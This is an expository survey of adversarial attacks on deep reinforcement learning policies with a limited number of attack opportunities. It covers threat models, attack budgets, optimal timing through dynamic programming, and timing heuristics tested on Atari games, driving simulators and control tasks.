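# Adversaries with limited attack opportunities: weaker threat models for robustness in reinforcement learning

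## What does it mean to limit how often an adversary can attack?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step it takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method, mostly with neural networks, for game playing, robot control and driving. In 2017 several groups found that small, deliberate changes to the inputs of such systems could severely degrade their performance. Most research since then has assumed an adversary who can interfere at every time step, though a smaller literature limits the adversary to only some of them.

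The video game Pong shows why the difference matters. A player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The player has time to correct a wrong move made while the ball is far away, but a wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with a trained Pong player in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. When they altered the image slightly at step 84, with the ball close, the player moved down instead of up and eventually missed. Altering the image at step 25, with the ball far away, had no effect on the reward.

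### Policies, returns and points of attack

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In Pong, the state covers the positions and motion of the ball and paddles. A policy maps what the program observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One complete run of the task is an episode, and its length in steps is the horizon, T. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, often with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the return in Pong is points won minus points lost, so it ranges from −21 to +21.

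An adversary can interfere with this loop at several points. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, separate attacks on observations from attacks on the workings of the environment. Altering an observation doesn't move the real ball, so it does harm only if it changes the action. An attack on the action comes later in the loop, for example, when the policy outputs "up" and the adversary sends "down" to the game. Attacks on rewards do damage only while the policy is still learning, because a finished policy no longer uses rewards. Most work on limited adversaries concerns attacks on observations, and the policy under attack, called the victim policy, has usually finished training.

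### Threat models and small perturbations

A threat model states what an adversary is assumed to want, know and be able to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. In reinforcement learning, the adversary normally wants to make the victim's return as low as possible. A white-box adversary has the victim's full network and parameters, while a black-box adversary lacks them and may have to work from a substitute.

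An adversary's capability needs a limit, because one who could replace the whole image would trivially succeed. The limit is commonly a maximum perturbation size, epsilon (ε). If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, means that no pixel may change by more than 0.01. Other norms measure the change across the whole image, so they can allow a large change to a few pixels.

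Epsilon limits how much the adversary can change at one step, but not how many steps it can attack. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a magnitude constraint, which limits the size of each change, from a volume constraint, which limits how much of the data the attacker can change.

### The every-step attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) set the pattern that most later work followed. They trained policies for four Atari games, including Pong, with three learning algorithms, and then perturbed every image a policy received. They used the fast gradient sign method, which came from image classification. The adversary takes the action the policy currently rates highest and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect that rating. It then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that makes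 the action less likely.

In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change that small vanishes when the image is rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour, so the adversary needs access to the numbers that enter the network. Under a different norm, the best perturbation in Pong added a fake ball below the real one. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, where the adversary trained its own policy for the same game and reused the perturbations that worked on it. These attacks did less damage when the adversary knew less about the victim, but the damage was still significant in most games.

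Each of these perturbations is computed for one image without considering any others. That makes sense for a classifier, where a mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. But in reinforcement learning, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, perturbations compound along the trajectory because a wrong move changes every later observation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the every-step adversary in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each state, the adversary may show the victim any observation from an allowed set, typically everything within ε of the true state, while the environment continues from the true state. They proved that finding the best such adversary against a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's reward is the victim's loss.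 In their experiments, an ε of 1/255 was enough to reduce a standard Pong policy's return from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Later researchers built stronger adversaries on this formalism. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), for example, trains the adversary by reinforcement learning. Attacks on deep reinforcement learning still mostly perturb each time step independently, according to *STA* (2026), a paper on driving policies.

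### Ways to restrict opportunity

Lin and colleagues formulated the alternative in a way that applies to most limited adversaries. Let b_t be 1 if the adversary attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, and let δ_t be the perturbation. The victim receives the true observation plus b_t × δ_t, with δ_t no larger than ε. The every-step adversary may set every b_t to 1. A limited adversary must satisfy a further condition, and the literature contains several such conditions.

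| Limit | Condition | What settles the moments |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on attacked steps | b_1 + … + b_T ≤ D | The adversary's choice |
| Fixed schedule | b_t = 1 only at every n-th step | The schedule |
| Random chance | An opening occurs with probability p at each step | Luck |
| One window | b_t = 1 only within one run of k consecutive steps | A single start time |
| Cost per attack | Any b_t, at a price c for each attack | The adversary's choice |
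| Shared perturbation size | Sum of squared sizes of all δ_t ≤ B² | The adversary's choice |

The number D is the attack budget, and d is the budget remaining partway through an episode. The attack rate is the share of steps attacked.

These limits leave each attack at full strength, whereas a smaller ε weakens every attack equally. If ε is small enough, no permitted perturbation changes any action, so even attacking at every step has no effect. A Pong adversary limited to one step in ten can skip the steps when the ball is far away and lose very little by it. Lin and colleagues built their strategically-timed attack on this observation, and *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) applies the same formulation to driving policies, with a yes-or-no variable for each step and a cap on the total. A cap can also apply to each period separately. The attacker in *Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies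 via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) is a radio jammer with limited power, which stops once it has used its share of the time slots in the current period. With a share of 0.3, it still held the victim's accuracy down to 34.6%.

Schedules and random openings also keep each attack at full strength, but the adversary doesn't choose when to attack. An attack on every sixth frame of Pong will only sometimes coincide with the ball's arrival. With random openings, the adversary also cannot count on a second chance to follow up on the first. A window instead lets the adversary force several errors in a row, then closes and gives the victim time to recover if it can. *CIVA* (2026) includes a one-sided window, in which the attacker perturbs every frame from some onset time until the episode ends.

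A penalty c for each attack doesn't fix the number of attacks. The adversary attacks whenever it expects to do more than c in damage, so raising c removes the least damaging attacks first, whereas lowering the perturbation bound ε weakens the more damaging ones too.

A shared limit on perturbation size comes closest to a limit on ε, because it restricts magnitude. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) give the adversary one total, B, to divide freely across the whole episode. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the total allows a perturbation of about 0.03B at each. Used on only ten steps, it allows about 0.32B at each, ten times as much. They give the example of Pong, where an adversary would concentrate its perturbations on the moments when the ball is near the paddle. Dividing the total badly weakens the attack. In *Black-Box Targeted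 Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns attacks during training, a greedy attacker that perturbs every step uses up its total early, and the victim then learns undisturbed.

### Stronger and weaker adversaries

An adversary that can attack at every step can do everything a limited adversary can, if both have the same ε, knowledge and victim. It can leave an observation unchanged, because making no change stays within the ε limit. It can therefore stop after D attacks, keep to a schedule, wait for a window, or decide at random at each step whether to attack.

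The consequence is an inequality. Write J(D) for the lowest expected return to which an adversary with budget D can hold a given policy. A larger budget only adds options, so

J(0) ≥ J(1) ≥ … ≥ J(T),

where J(0) is the clean return, the return when nobody attacks, and J(T) is the return against the best every-step adversary. One detail needs checking. An adversary with a budget has to remember how much of it is left, while the adversary of Zhang and colleagues looks only at the current state. This costs the every-step adversary nothing. Against a fixed policy without memory it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and in such a process a rule based on the current state alone does as well as any rule that also uses the past (over a fixed horizon, the state has to include the time).

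Some of the limited models are special cases of others. Attacking at every n-th step is a special case of a cap of about T/n attacks, and attacking only within a window of k steps is a special case of a cap of k. A shared total equal to what D full-size attacks would use allows every strategy available under a cap of D attacks, but it also allows a single perturbation of √D times ε, which an adversary limited to ε at every step could not make.

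So a policy that keeps its return above some level against the every-step adversary also does so against the limited ones. The converse is false, and an extension of a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step if it observes the true state, for a return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. An every-step adversary who can pass off any state as any other makes it choose wrongly each time, reducing its return to 0. A second policy chooses at random in every state and earns 50 with or without attacks, because its choices don't depend on what it observes. If the number of attacks is capped, the first policy loses one reward per attack and earns 1 at every other step. Even 68 attacks at the start leave it with slightly more than 50. The random policy is therefore far better against the every-step adversary but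 worse against any adversary limited to 68 attacks or fewer. The inequality holds for each policy but doesn't determine which policy is better.

The claim also concerns the best adversary of each kind, while experiments use whatever attack the experimenters could build. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained for robustness on a simulated hopping robot had a return of about 3,523 without attack. One every-step attack left the return at 3,666, no worse than before, and another with the same ε reduced it to 1,403. A well-timed attack on a few steps could easily do more damage than the first attack without contradicting the claim.

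Measured results tend to follow the expected order. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that carry a learned memory from frame to frame, and scored them across several perturbation sizes on a scale where 1 is a perfect result. Against one of the attacks, an agent called R2-Dreamer scored 0.44 when every frame was perturbed, 0.68 when every second frame was perturbed and 0.94 when every sixth was. The timing of the attacks also mattered, because perturbing only the second half of the episode gave a score of 0.74, even though it affected the same number of frames as perturbing every second one.

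A limited adversary must choose when to attack, which an every-step adversary doesn't have to do. Lin and colleagues note that an episode of T steps allows 2^T patterns of timing, and each attack changes the situations in which later ones would occur. The limit also makes good results harder to interpret. A low return against a limited adversary shows that the victim is vulnerable to an every-step adversary too, since that adversary could do at least as much harm. A high return might reflect a robust policy, poor timing by the adversary, or a budget too small to matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones. Whether surviving a limited adversary is evidence of robustness in practice depends on how well the limit matches the adversaries a deployed system will meet.

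## How would an ideal adversary spend a fixed number of attacks?

The natural benchmark for an adversary's timing is an ideal adversary that knows the victim's policy, the rewards and the rules of the environment, and has all the computing time it needs. The victim's policy stays fixed, so the victim doesn't learn during the attack or play more cautiously after losing a few points.

### The optimisation problem

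The adversary chooses every indicator b_t and perturbation δ_t together:

minimise E[r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(T−1) r_T]

subject to b_t ∈ {0, 1}, no δ_t larger than ε, and b_1 + … + b_T ≤ D,

where r_t is the victim's reward at step t. Lin and colleagues posed the problem this way, without the discount, but didn't solve it. It is a mixed-integer programme, since the b_t can only be 0 or 1 while the perturbations vary continuously, and such problems are hard in general.

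The adversary can either attack or not at each step, so an episode of T steps has 2^T possible attack timings, or about 10^30 for 100 steps. Allowing at most five attacks still leaves about 79 million. For each timing, the adversary would also need to find the best perturbations, and it can't do this one step at a time because each attack affects the later ones. Lin and colleagues therefore used a heuristic.

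A list of timings has a second problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve. If the environment is random, the best moments to attack differ from one episode to the next. A Pong adversary that commits in advance to step 84 will often attack when the ball is on the wrong side of the screen. It needs a rule for deciding whether to attack based on the current state.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

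Such a rule needs only the state of the game, s, and the remaining budget, d. The timing of earlier attacks doesn't matter, because their effects are already part of the current state. The pair (s, d) therefore works as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. Each attack lowers d by one, and at d = 0 the adversary can no longer attack.

Let V_t(s, d) be the lowest expected return to which the adversary can hold the victim from step t onwards. Then

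V_t(s, d) = min { hold, attack }

hold = E[r_t + γ V_{t+1}(s′, d)], where the victim acts on the true observation

attack = min over δ of E[r_t + γ V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)], where the victim acts on s + δ

Here s′ is the next state, V is zero after the last step, and V_t(s, 0) is the victim's value when no attacks remain. This is a Bellman recursion, the standard way to solve a decision process, and it works backwards from the last step. It requires computing T × (D + 1) values for each state, which is 600 with 100 steps and a cap of five attacks.

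Rearranging the two options gives the timing rule. The adversary should attack when

E_true[r_t + γ V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)] − E_false[r_t + γ V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)] > γ E_true[V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1) − V_{t+1}(s′, d)],

where "true" and "false" refer to what the victim observes. The left side is the damage done now, if d − 1 attacks remain afterwards in either case. The right side is the value of keeping the attack, meaning the extra damage that one more attack could do later. An attack on a harmful moment can still be a mistake if a better moment is likely to come.

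The same technique appears outside the study of attacks. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that can act only a limited number of times. They add the number of remaining actions to its state and prove that the Bellman equation holds for the enlarged problem. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) does this for two players, with a separate counter for each.

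Control engineers had reached a similar rule for radio jamming some years earlier. *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2010) studies a jammer who can block the signal between a controller and a machine only a limited number of times. According to Gupta, Langbort and Başar's summary in *One-Stage Control Over an Adversarial Channel with Finite Codelength* (2011), the jammer's best strategy is to jam when the machine's state exceeds a threshold that depends on the time step and the number of jams already used. This holds even though the controller also plays optimally, which makes it a harder opponent than a fixed victim.

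### A three-step example

Suppose an episode has three steps, and an attack at any step would reduce the victim's return by that step's stake, which is 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 1. The adversary sees the current stake before deciding whether to attack, but not the later ones, and attacking doesn't change them. There is no discounting.

Suppose first that the adversary has one attack. Step 3 is the last step, so an adversary that still has its attack uses it and expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Waiting at step 2 is therefore worth 2.8, so the adversary should attack if the stake is 10 and wait if the stake is 1, for an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 4.24. The same reasoning at step 1 gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.24 = 5.392. An adversary that attacked at one random step would expect only 2.8.

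With two attacks, the adversary can attack at step 1, collecting the stake and keeping one attack worth 4.24, or hold both attacks for the two remaining steps, where they are worth 2 × 2.8 = 5.6. Keeping the second attack is therefore worth 5.6 − 4.24 = 1.36, so the adversary still passes up a stake of 1. Its expected total is 0.2 × 14.24 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 7.328. With three attacks, it attacks at every step.

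| Attacks allowed | Expected damage, best timing | Expected damage, random steps | Attack at step 1 if the stake exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.392 | 2.8 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 7.328 | 5.6 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |

Good timing nearly doubles the damage of a single attack, adds about 31% to the damage of two, and adds nothing once the adversary can attack at every step. The best threshold also depends on the budget. If the first stake is 3, an adversary with two attacks should use one on it, but an adversary with only one attack should wait.

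This adversary knows how likely each stake is. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) drops that assumption for data arriving in a stream, where an attacker can alter only k items and must decide on each as it arrives. This is a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. When k is below five, the paper's algorithm, VIRTUAL+, is the best possible among those that use a single threshold. It is better suited to attacking a classifier than a game-playing policy, because in this setting altering one item does not change later ones.

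### Adding up the damage

In most environments an attack does change what comes later, so the damage isn't simply a sum of stakes fixed in advance. There is still an exact way to divide it among the attacked steps. It uses the advantage, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define as the value of taking a given action minus the value of the policy's usual behaviour. For a victim under attack, the relevant version is the clean advantage,

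A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the victim's expected return from s without attacks, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a now and nobody attacks afterwards. (Over a fixed horizon both also depend on the time step.) In Pong, a wrong move has a clean advantage near zero while the ball is far away, and a clearly negative one as the ball arrives.

Now follow the victim along an attacked episode. At every step, attacked or not, the definition gives

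E[A(s_t, a_t)] = E[r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)].

If we multiply each line by γ^(t−1) and add the lines, the γ V(s_{t+1}) term from each step cancels the −V(s_{t+1}) term from the next. This leaves the discounted reward under attack minus V(s_1), and the average of V(s_1) is the clean return. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to prove the general result, known as the performance difference lemma.

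A limited adversary allows one more simplification. At an unattacked step the victim behaves as usual, so its clean advantage averages zero. (This requires the adversary to decide before the victim's action is drawn, as it does when it alters observations.) Only the attacked steps remain:

return under attack − clean return = E_attacked[ Σ b_t γ^(t−1) A(s_t, a_t) ].

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the general identity to improve policies, because an update with a non-negative expected advantage in every state can't lower the return. An adversary wants to lower the return, and its attack can't help the victim if every action it forces has a clean advantage of zero or below. But if the victim's usual action is poor, a perturbation may push it towards a better one. This is one possible reason why some attacks slightly raise a policy's return.

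When only one attack is left (d = 1), the "damage now" in the timing rule assumes no attacks afterwards, so it equals minus the clean advantage. With more attacks left, the two can differ a great deal.

### Why a second attack can be worth more than the first

In the three-step example, the first attack is worth 5.392, the second adds 1.936 and the third 1.072. Gains can be expected to shrink like this elsewhere only if earlier attacks do not change the stakes at the remaining moments. A sensible adversary then uses its first attack on the best moment and later ones on what is left.

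A robot is walking along the middle of a narrow bridge. One wrong step takes it to the edge, and if it isn't attacked again, it steps back without losing reward. A second wrong step makes it fall, which loses 10 reward and ends the episode. The wrong step has a clean advantage of 0 in the middle and −10 at the edge, but the robot never goes to the edge by itself. An adversary therefore needs two attacks to do any damage.

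The identity accounts for this because its expectation is over the attacked trajectory rather than the clean one. The first attack contributes nothing to the sum, but it moves the robot to a place where the second contributes −10. Someone who calculated the clean advantage at each step of an ordinary walk would find only zeros and conclude that the robot was safe. An adversary that attacked only when the clean advantage was negative would never attack. The recursion finds the attack because it gives the edge with one attack left a value of −10 and carries that value back to the middle with two attacks left.

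A test with a small attack budget doesn't show how a policy will do with a slightly larger one. The total damage can't exceed D times the largest loss from any single wrong action, but that loss may occur in a state that the agent never reaches under smaller budgets.

Physical systems seem to behave more like the bridge than like the three stakes. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trains an adversary to crash simulated machines by jamming their control loop for as little time as possible. When the task is to balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the adversary starts at once and jams in a single block, for about 22 control ticks on average. Jamming in one block from the start takes 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes in either task. On a simulated quadrotor, however, the trained adversary waits one tick, splits its jamming into 1.79 blocks on average, and causes a crash every time.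 A greedy schedule that starts at once and uses one block needs 2.7 times as much jamming and crashes the quadrotor only 58% of the time.

### How hard it is to compute the best attack

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) address whether this exact recursion is practical for a broad class of attacks. Their adversary can alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward, each at a different moment within the same step. They construct a decision process for the adversary, called a meta-MDP, whose state records what has happened so far in the current step. Because the adversary moves four times in each step of the game, they replace the discount factor γ with its fourth root.

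An optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack, and the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem. The adversary can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time if it knows the environment and the victim, or learn one from a polynomial number of interactions if it doesn't. Both results require that rewards take finitely many values or that the adversary doesn't change them. The meta-MDP can also model a victim with limited memory if its state includes that memory.

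McMahan and colleagues let the set of permitted alterations depend only on the current step, so their model has no cap on the number of attacks. It is easy to add one by including d in the state and permitting only "no change" once d reaches zero. This multiplies the number of states by D + 1, and the optimal capped attack can still be computed in polynomial time. But that time is polynomial in the number of states, which helps little in a game played from images, because the number of possible images is enormous.

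Defence is harder. The victim must commit to a policy knowing that the adversary will respond with the best attack against it. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the adversary can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof allows the adversary only one false observation in each state. The victim must then act on incomplete information about its true state, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The adversary in this proof alters observations throughout the episode, so the result doesn't settle how hard defence is when the cap on attacks is small.

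An optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time if the victim sees the true state and the adversary can't alter its observations. The adversary then acts after seeing the victim's action, so the victim can work backwards from the end of the episode, allowing for the adversary's best reply at each step. McMahan and colleagues illustrate attack and defence on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the adversary can strike only in two unmonitored regions. The best ordinary route earns 3 without attacks, but it passes through one of these regions, and its value drops to −100 under false observations and −160 under altered actions. The defended route passes between the two regions and still earns 3. The victim can avoid attacks here by staying out of those regions, which it couldn't do if the adversary were limited only in its number of attacks.

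### Learning the attack when the table is too large

For larger problems, the adversary can use reinforcement learning. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) starts from the same kind of decision process, in which the adversary's action is the false state it shows to the victim. An adversary that knows the environment and the victim can solve this process directly. Otherwise, it observes the states and the victim's rewards, and learns by trial and error which false states do the most harm.

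The problem is difficult because the adversary must choose a false state from all the states within range. Russo and Proutiere mostly use DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, which outputs one perturbation instead of rating every candidate. A final layer of the network shrinks any perturbation larger than ε. They also show that the adversary can judge a false state by the action it induces, so two false states that induce the same action are equally good. This makes learning considerably easier when the victim has only a few actions.

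The baseline is a gradient attack, which looks for the perturbation most likely to make the victim take the action it rates worst, without considering later attacks. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the victim's average return was −103.4 without attack and −134.6 under the gradient attack with ε = 0.05. The learned attack lowered it to −163.2, or −173.6 when gradients guided the adversary's exploration. In Pong, four numbers described the screen, giving the positions of the ball and the paddles, and the adversary could change one of them by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the adversary had reduced the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum.

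These attacks occur at every step. A capped version would need d as an extra input and the option not to attack, and the network would have to learn when to attack as well as how to perturb. The formulation is optimal, but a neural network trained on it may fall short of the optimum, so the damage it does is only a lower bound on what an ideal adversary could do.

Russo and Proutiere also give an upper bound. If no permitted perturbation changes the victim's action probabilities by more than α (in total variation distance), then the loss is at most

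2α (R + γ V_max) / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest reward and V_max the largest clean value, both in absolute size. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from allowing an attack at every step forever. With a cap, the clean-advantage identity leaves only D terms, and the factor falls to (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ten attacks, that is 9.6 instead of 100. The bound can be very loose, but it improves with a smoother policy and with a tighter cap.

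### A price for each attack

If the adversary pays a price c per attack instead of facing a hard cap, the choice in the recursion becomes

V_t(s) = min { hold, attack + c },

with no budget to keep track of. The price takes over the role of the value of keeping an attack. Under a cap, that value changes with the state, the time and the budget, while a price stays the same throughout.

Both versions can represent the energy of a radio jammer. A battery with enough charge for a fixed number of jams sets a cap, while mains power adds a cost to each jam. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (2024) uses the second version. In each time slot the attacker's reward is s(t) − λa(t), where s(t) is the system's current state, a(t) is 1 if the attacker jams and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of a jam. The best policy is again a threshold, and the paper gives an algorithm to find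 it for any λ.

Mguni and colleagues give a general learning method for problems where each action carries a penalty. One learned policy decides whether to act, and another decides what to do. In a simulated driving task with three zones of increasing penalties for slow driving, raising the fixed penalty for accelerating made the agent concentrate on the zone where slow driving was penalised most. The method is not specific to attacks, but an adversary penalised for each perturbation faces the same problem. Discounting can also have a mild effect of this kind. *Sharpening the Spear*, which keeps a hard cap on attacks, discounts the adversary's reward partly to encourage it to reach its goal in few steps.

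A fixed penalty per attack limits the number of attacks only on average. In the three-step example, any penalty between 1 and 10 leads the adversary to attack every stake of 10 and no others. It makes 0.6 attacks per episode on average and does 6 in damage, more than the 5.392 achieved under a cap of one. It does better because it can attack two or three times in the few episodes with several stakes of 10, and not at all in the 51% with none. An evaluation that reports an average attack rate therefore allows a stronger adversary than one that enforces the same number in every episode.

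A fixed penalty per attack also cannot reproduce every cap on the number of attacks. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward, instead of nothing, for the first wrong step on the bridge, and the fall brings its total loss to 10. If the penalty is above 5, the adversary doesn't attack, because the penalties for two attacks would exceed the 10 it gains. If the penalty is below 5, it attacks at least twice. No penalty makes it stop at one attack, so an experimenter who varied the penalty would never observe the effect of a single attack.

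## How do practical attacks choose their moments, and how few do they need?

An ideal adversary attacks when the damage it can do now exceeds the value of keeping the attack for later. Practical adversaries can rarely compute either quantity, because both require a full model of the environment and the victim. Russo and Proutiere note that the attacks before theirs were heuristics built on methods for fooling image classifiers. The first timing rules were also heuristics, which estimated the importance of a moment from the victim's own network. Later adversaries predicted a few steps ahead or learned by trial and error when to attack.

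### Reading the victim's own network

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the victim's own estimate of its future return to decide when to attack. The victim was a Pong player trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate V(s) of the expected return from each state. The adversary attacked whenever V(s) was above 1.4, aiming to disrupt the victim when it was close to winning a point.

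The guided attacks came to about 120 per episode. Kos and Song also attacked every tenth frame regardless of the situation, which came to about 125. The guided attacks were very effective, while the evenly spaced ones did little damage. The difference is hard to quantify because the results appear only as curves of the score over time. The perturbation size is also unclear, because the text gives an ε of 0.001 but the plots are labelled 0.005.

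A third schedule helps explain why the evenly spaced attacks failed. The adversary again computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame, but also applied it to the next nine frames. This worked as well as computing a new perturbation for every frame, so the evenly spaced attacks probably failed because the nine clean frames between perturbations gave the victim time to correct its position.

A high value estimate is an imperfect guide to when to attack, because the estimate can be high even when the victim's next action doesn't matter. If a Pong player has just hit a shot that the opponent can't reach, its value estimate is high, but it could move anywhere without losing the point. The clean advantage compares actions with each other, so it would be near zero for every action at that moment.

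Lin and colleagues used a rule that does compare actions. Their strategically-timed attack measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The adversary attacks when c(s) is at least β, a threshold it sets in advance, and perturbs the observation to induce the least preferred action. The assumption is that a well-trained policy spreads its probability evenly when nothing depends on the choice, and concentrates it when a mistake would be costly.

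Some victims don't output probabilities. DQN, another standard algorithm, estimates the return Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Lin and colleagues converted these estimates to probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), with the temperature τ set to 1.

They tested the rule on A3C and DQN players in five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. For each player, they varied β to find the lowest attack rate that reduced the score as much as attacking at every step. On average, this rate was 25%. Except in Pong, the DQN players were more vulnerable than the A3C players.

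A fixed threshold works much like a fixed price per attack, so the figure of 25% is an average and not a cap.

The softmax also makes the gap depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a victim has two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1. With a temperature of 1, the gap is 0.05. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would leave the victim's best policy unchanged, but it would raise the difference in Q-values to 10 and the gap to 0.9999. A threshold that works for one victim may therefore be meaningless for another.

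Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, took all the action probabilities into account. They measured the victim's uncertainty by the normalised entropy

ζ = −Σ p_i log p_i / log m,

where p_i is the probability of action i and m is the number of actions. It is 0 if the victim is certain of its action and 1 if it considers all actions equally good. The adversary attacks when ζ falls below a threshold. It doesn't need the victim's parameters, because it finds its perturbations by trying up to 400 of them on each frame and observing the action probabilities.

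Their most striking result came from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The adversary could change only one pixel per frame, though to any brightness. On average, it attacked six of 535 frames and reduced a DQN player's score from 224 to 13.7. A player trained with PPO, another common algorithm, also lost much of its score after attacks on 27 frames. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six attacks are little more than one per life.

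Qu and colleagues also found that the DQN players in Pong and Seaquest seemed to withstand higher thresholds than the others. They attributed this to the conversion from Q-values to probabilities, which left fewer frames below any given threshold, so these players were attacked less often.

Rules based on action probabilities can also miss critical moments. Kos and Song point out that Pong has six actions but only three effects. Suppose the victim must move up and splits its probability equally between two actions that do so. Its preference gap is 0.5 and its normalised entropy is 0.39. If it put all its probability on one of them, the gap would be 1 and the entropy 0. A wrong move would do the same harm in both cases, but an adversary with a threshold of 0.6 on the gap, or 0.3 on the entropy, would attack only in the second.

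### Predicting the next few steps

Lin and colleagues also tried an "enchanting attack", which plans ahead to bring the victim to a chosen state. The adversary trains a model to predict future video frames, uses it to search for a sequence of actions that ends near the target state, and perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action. It then plans again from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The adversary attacks at every step on the way to the target, so this method doesn't limit the number of attacks.

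Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction to reduce the number of attacks. Their critical point attack needs a model of the environment and a danger score g(s), which the adversary writes for each task. At each step the adversary first predicts the state M steps ahead if it does nothing. It then considers every way of forcing the victim's next N actions, with N no larger than M, and predicts the state that each would lead to. It attacks if

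| g(state with attack) − g(state without attack) | > Δ

for one of these sequences, and otherwise waits a step and repeats the calculation.

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the danger score was the car's distance from the centre of the track. The adversary considered 200 steering angles for a single attack (N = 1) and looked three steps ahead (M = 3), because a wrong turn takes a few steps to have an effect. It predicted critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. With Δ at about 0.82, the most effective setting, one attack usually made the car crash or lose control.

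For Pong and Breakout, the danger score combined the distance between paddle and ball with the probability that the ball would get past. It took two wrong moves to make these agents miss. As in the bridge example, the first attack does no damage by itself, so it helps that the planner evaluates two forced actions together.

Sun and colleagues compared the planner with the preference gap on the same games. To do as much damage as the planner, an adversary using the gap had to attack 9.0% of steps in Pong, with a minimum of six attacks, and 4.5% in Breakout, with a minimum of five. The two methods mostly identified the same moments as critical, but the planner's measure separated them more clearly from the rest.

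In TORCS the two methods chose different moments to attack. The gap requires a fixed list of actions, so Sun and colleagues trained an A3C driver that chose among seven steering positions. An adversary using the gap needed about 80 attacks in a 400-step episode to match the effect of one attack by the planner. It mostly attacked between steps 65 and 95, when the car was on a straight, while the planner tended to attack between steps 105 and 135, when the car was close to a corner.

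Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which increases with speed along the track and decreases with distance from the centre. They argue that the driver collects more reward on the straight and so prefers its chosen action more strongly there, even though these steps aren't critical. After a wrong turn on a straight, the driver loses some reward but can usually return to the centre. Near a corner the car is less stable, and the same mistake can end in a crash.

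An accurate clean advantage would have identified the corner, because a single error there is enough to cause a crash and lose all later reward. The victim's action probabilities were a poor substitute because they reflect how sure the victim is of its choice, and a driver can be very sure of a choice that matters little.

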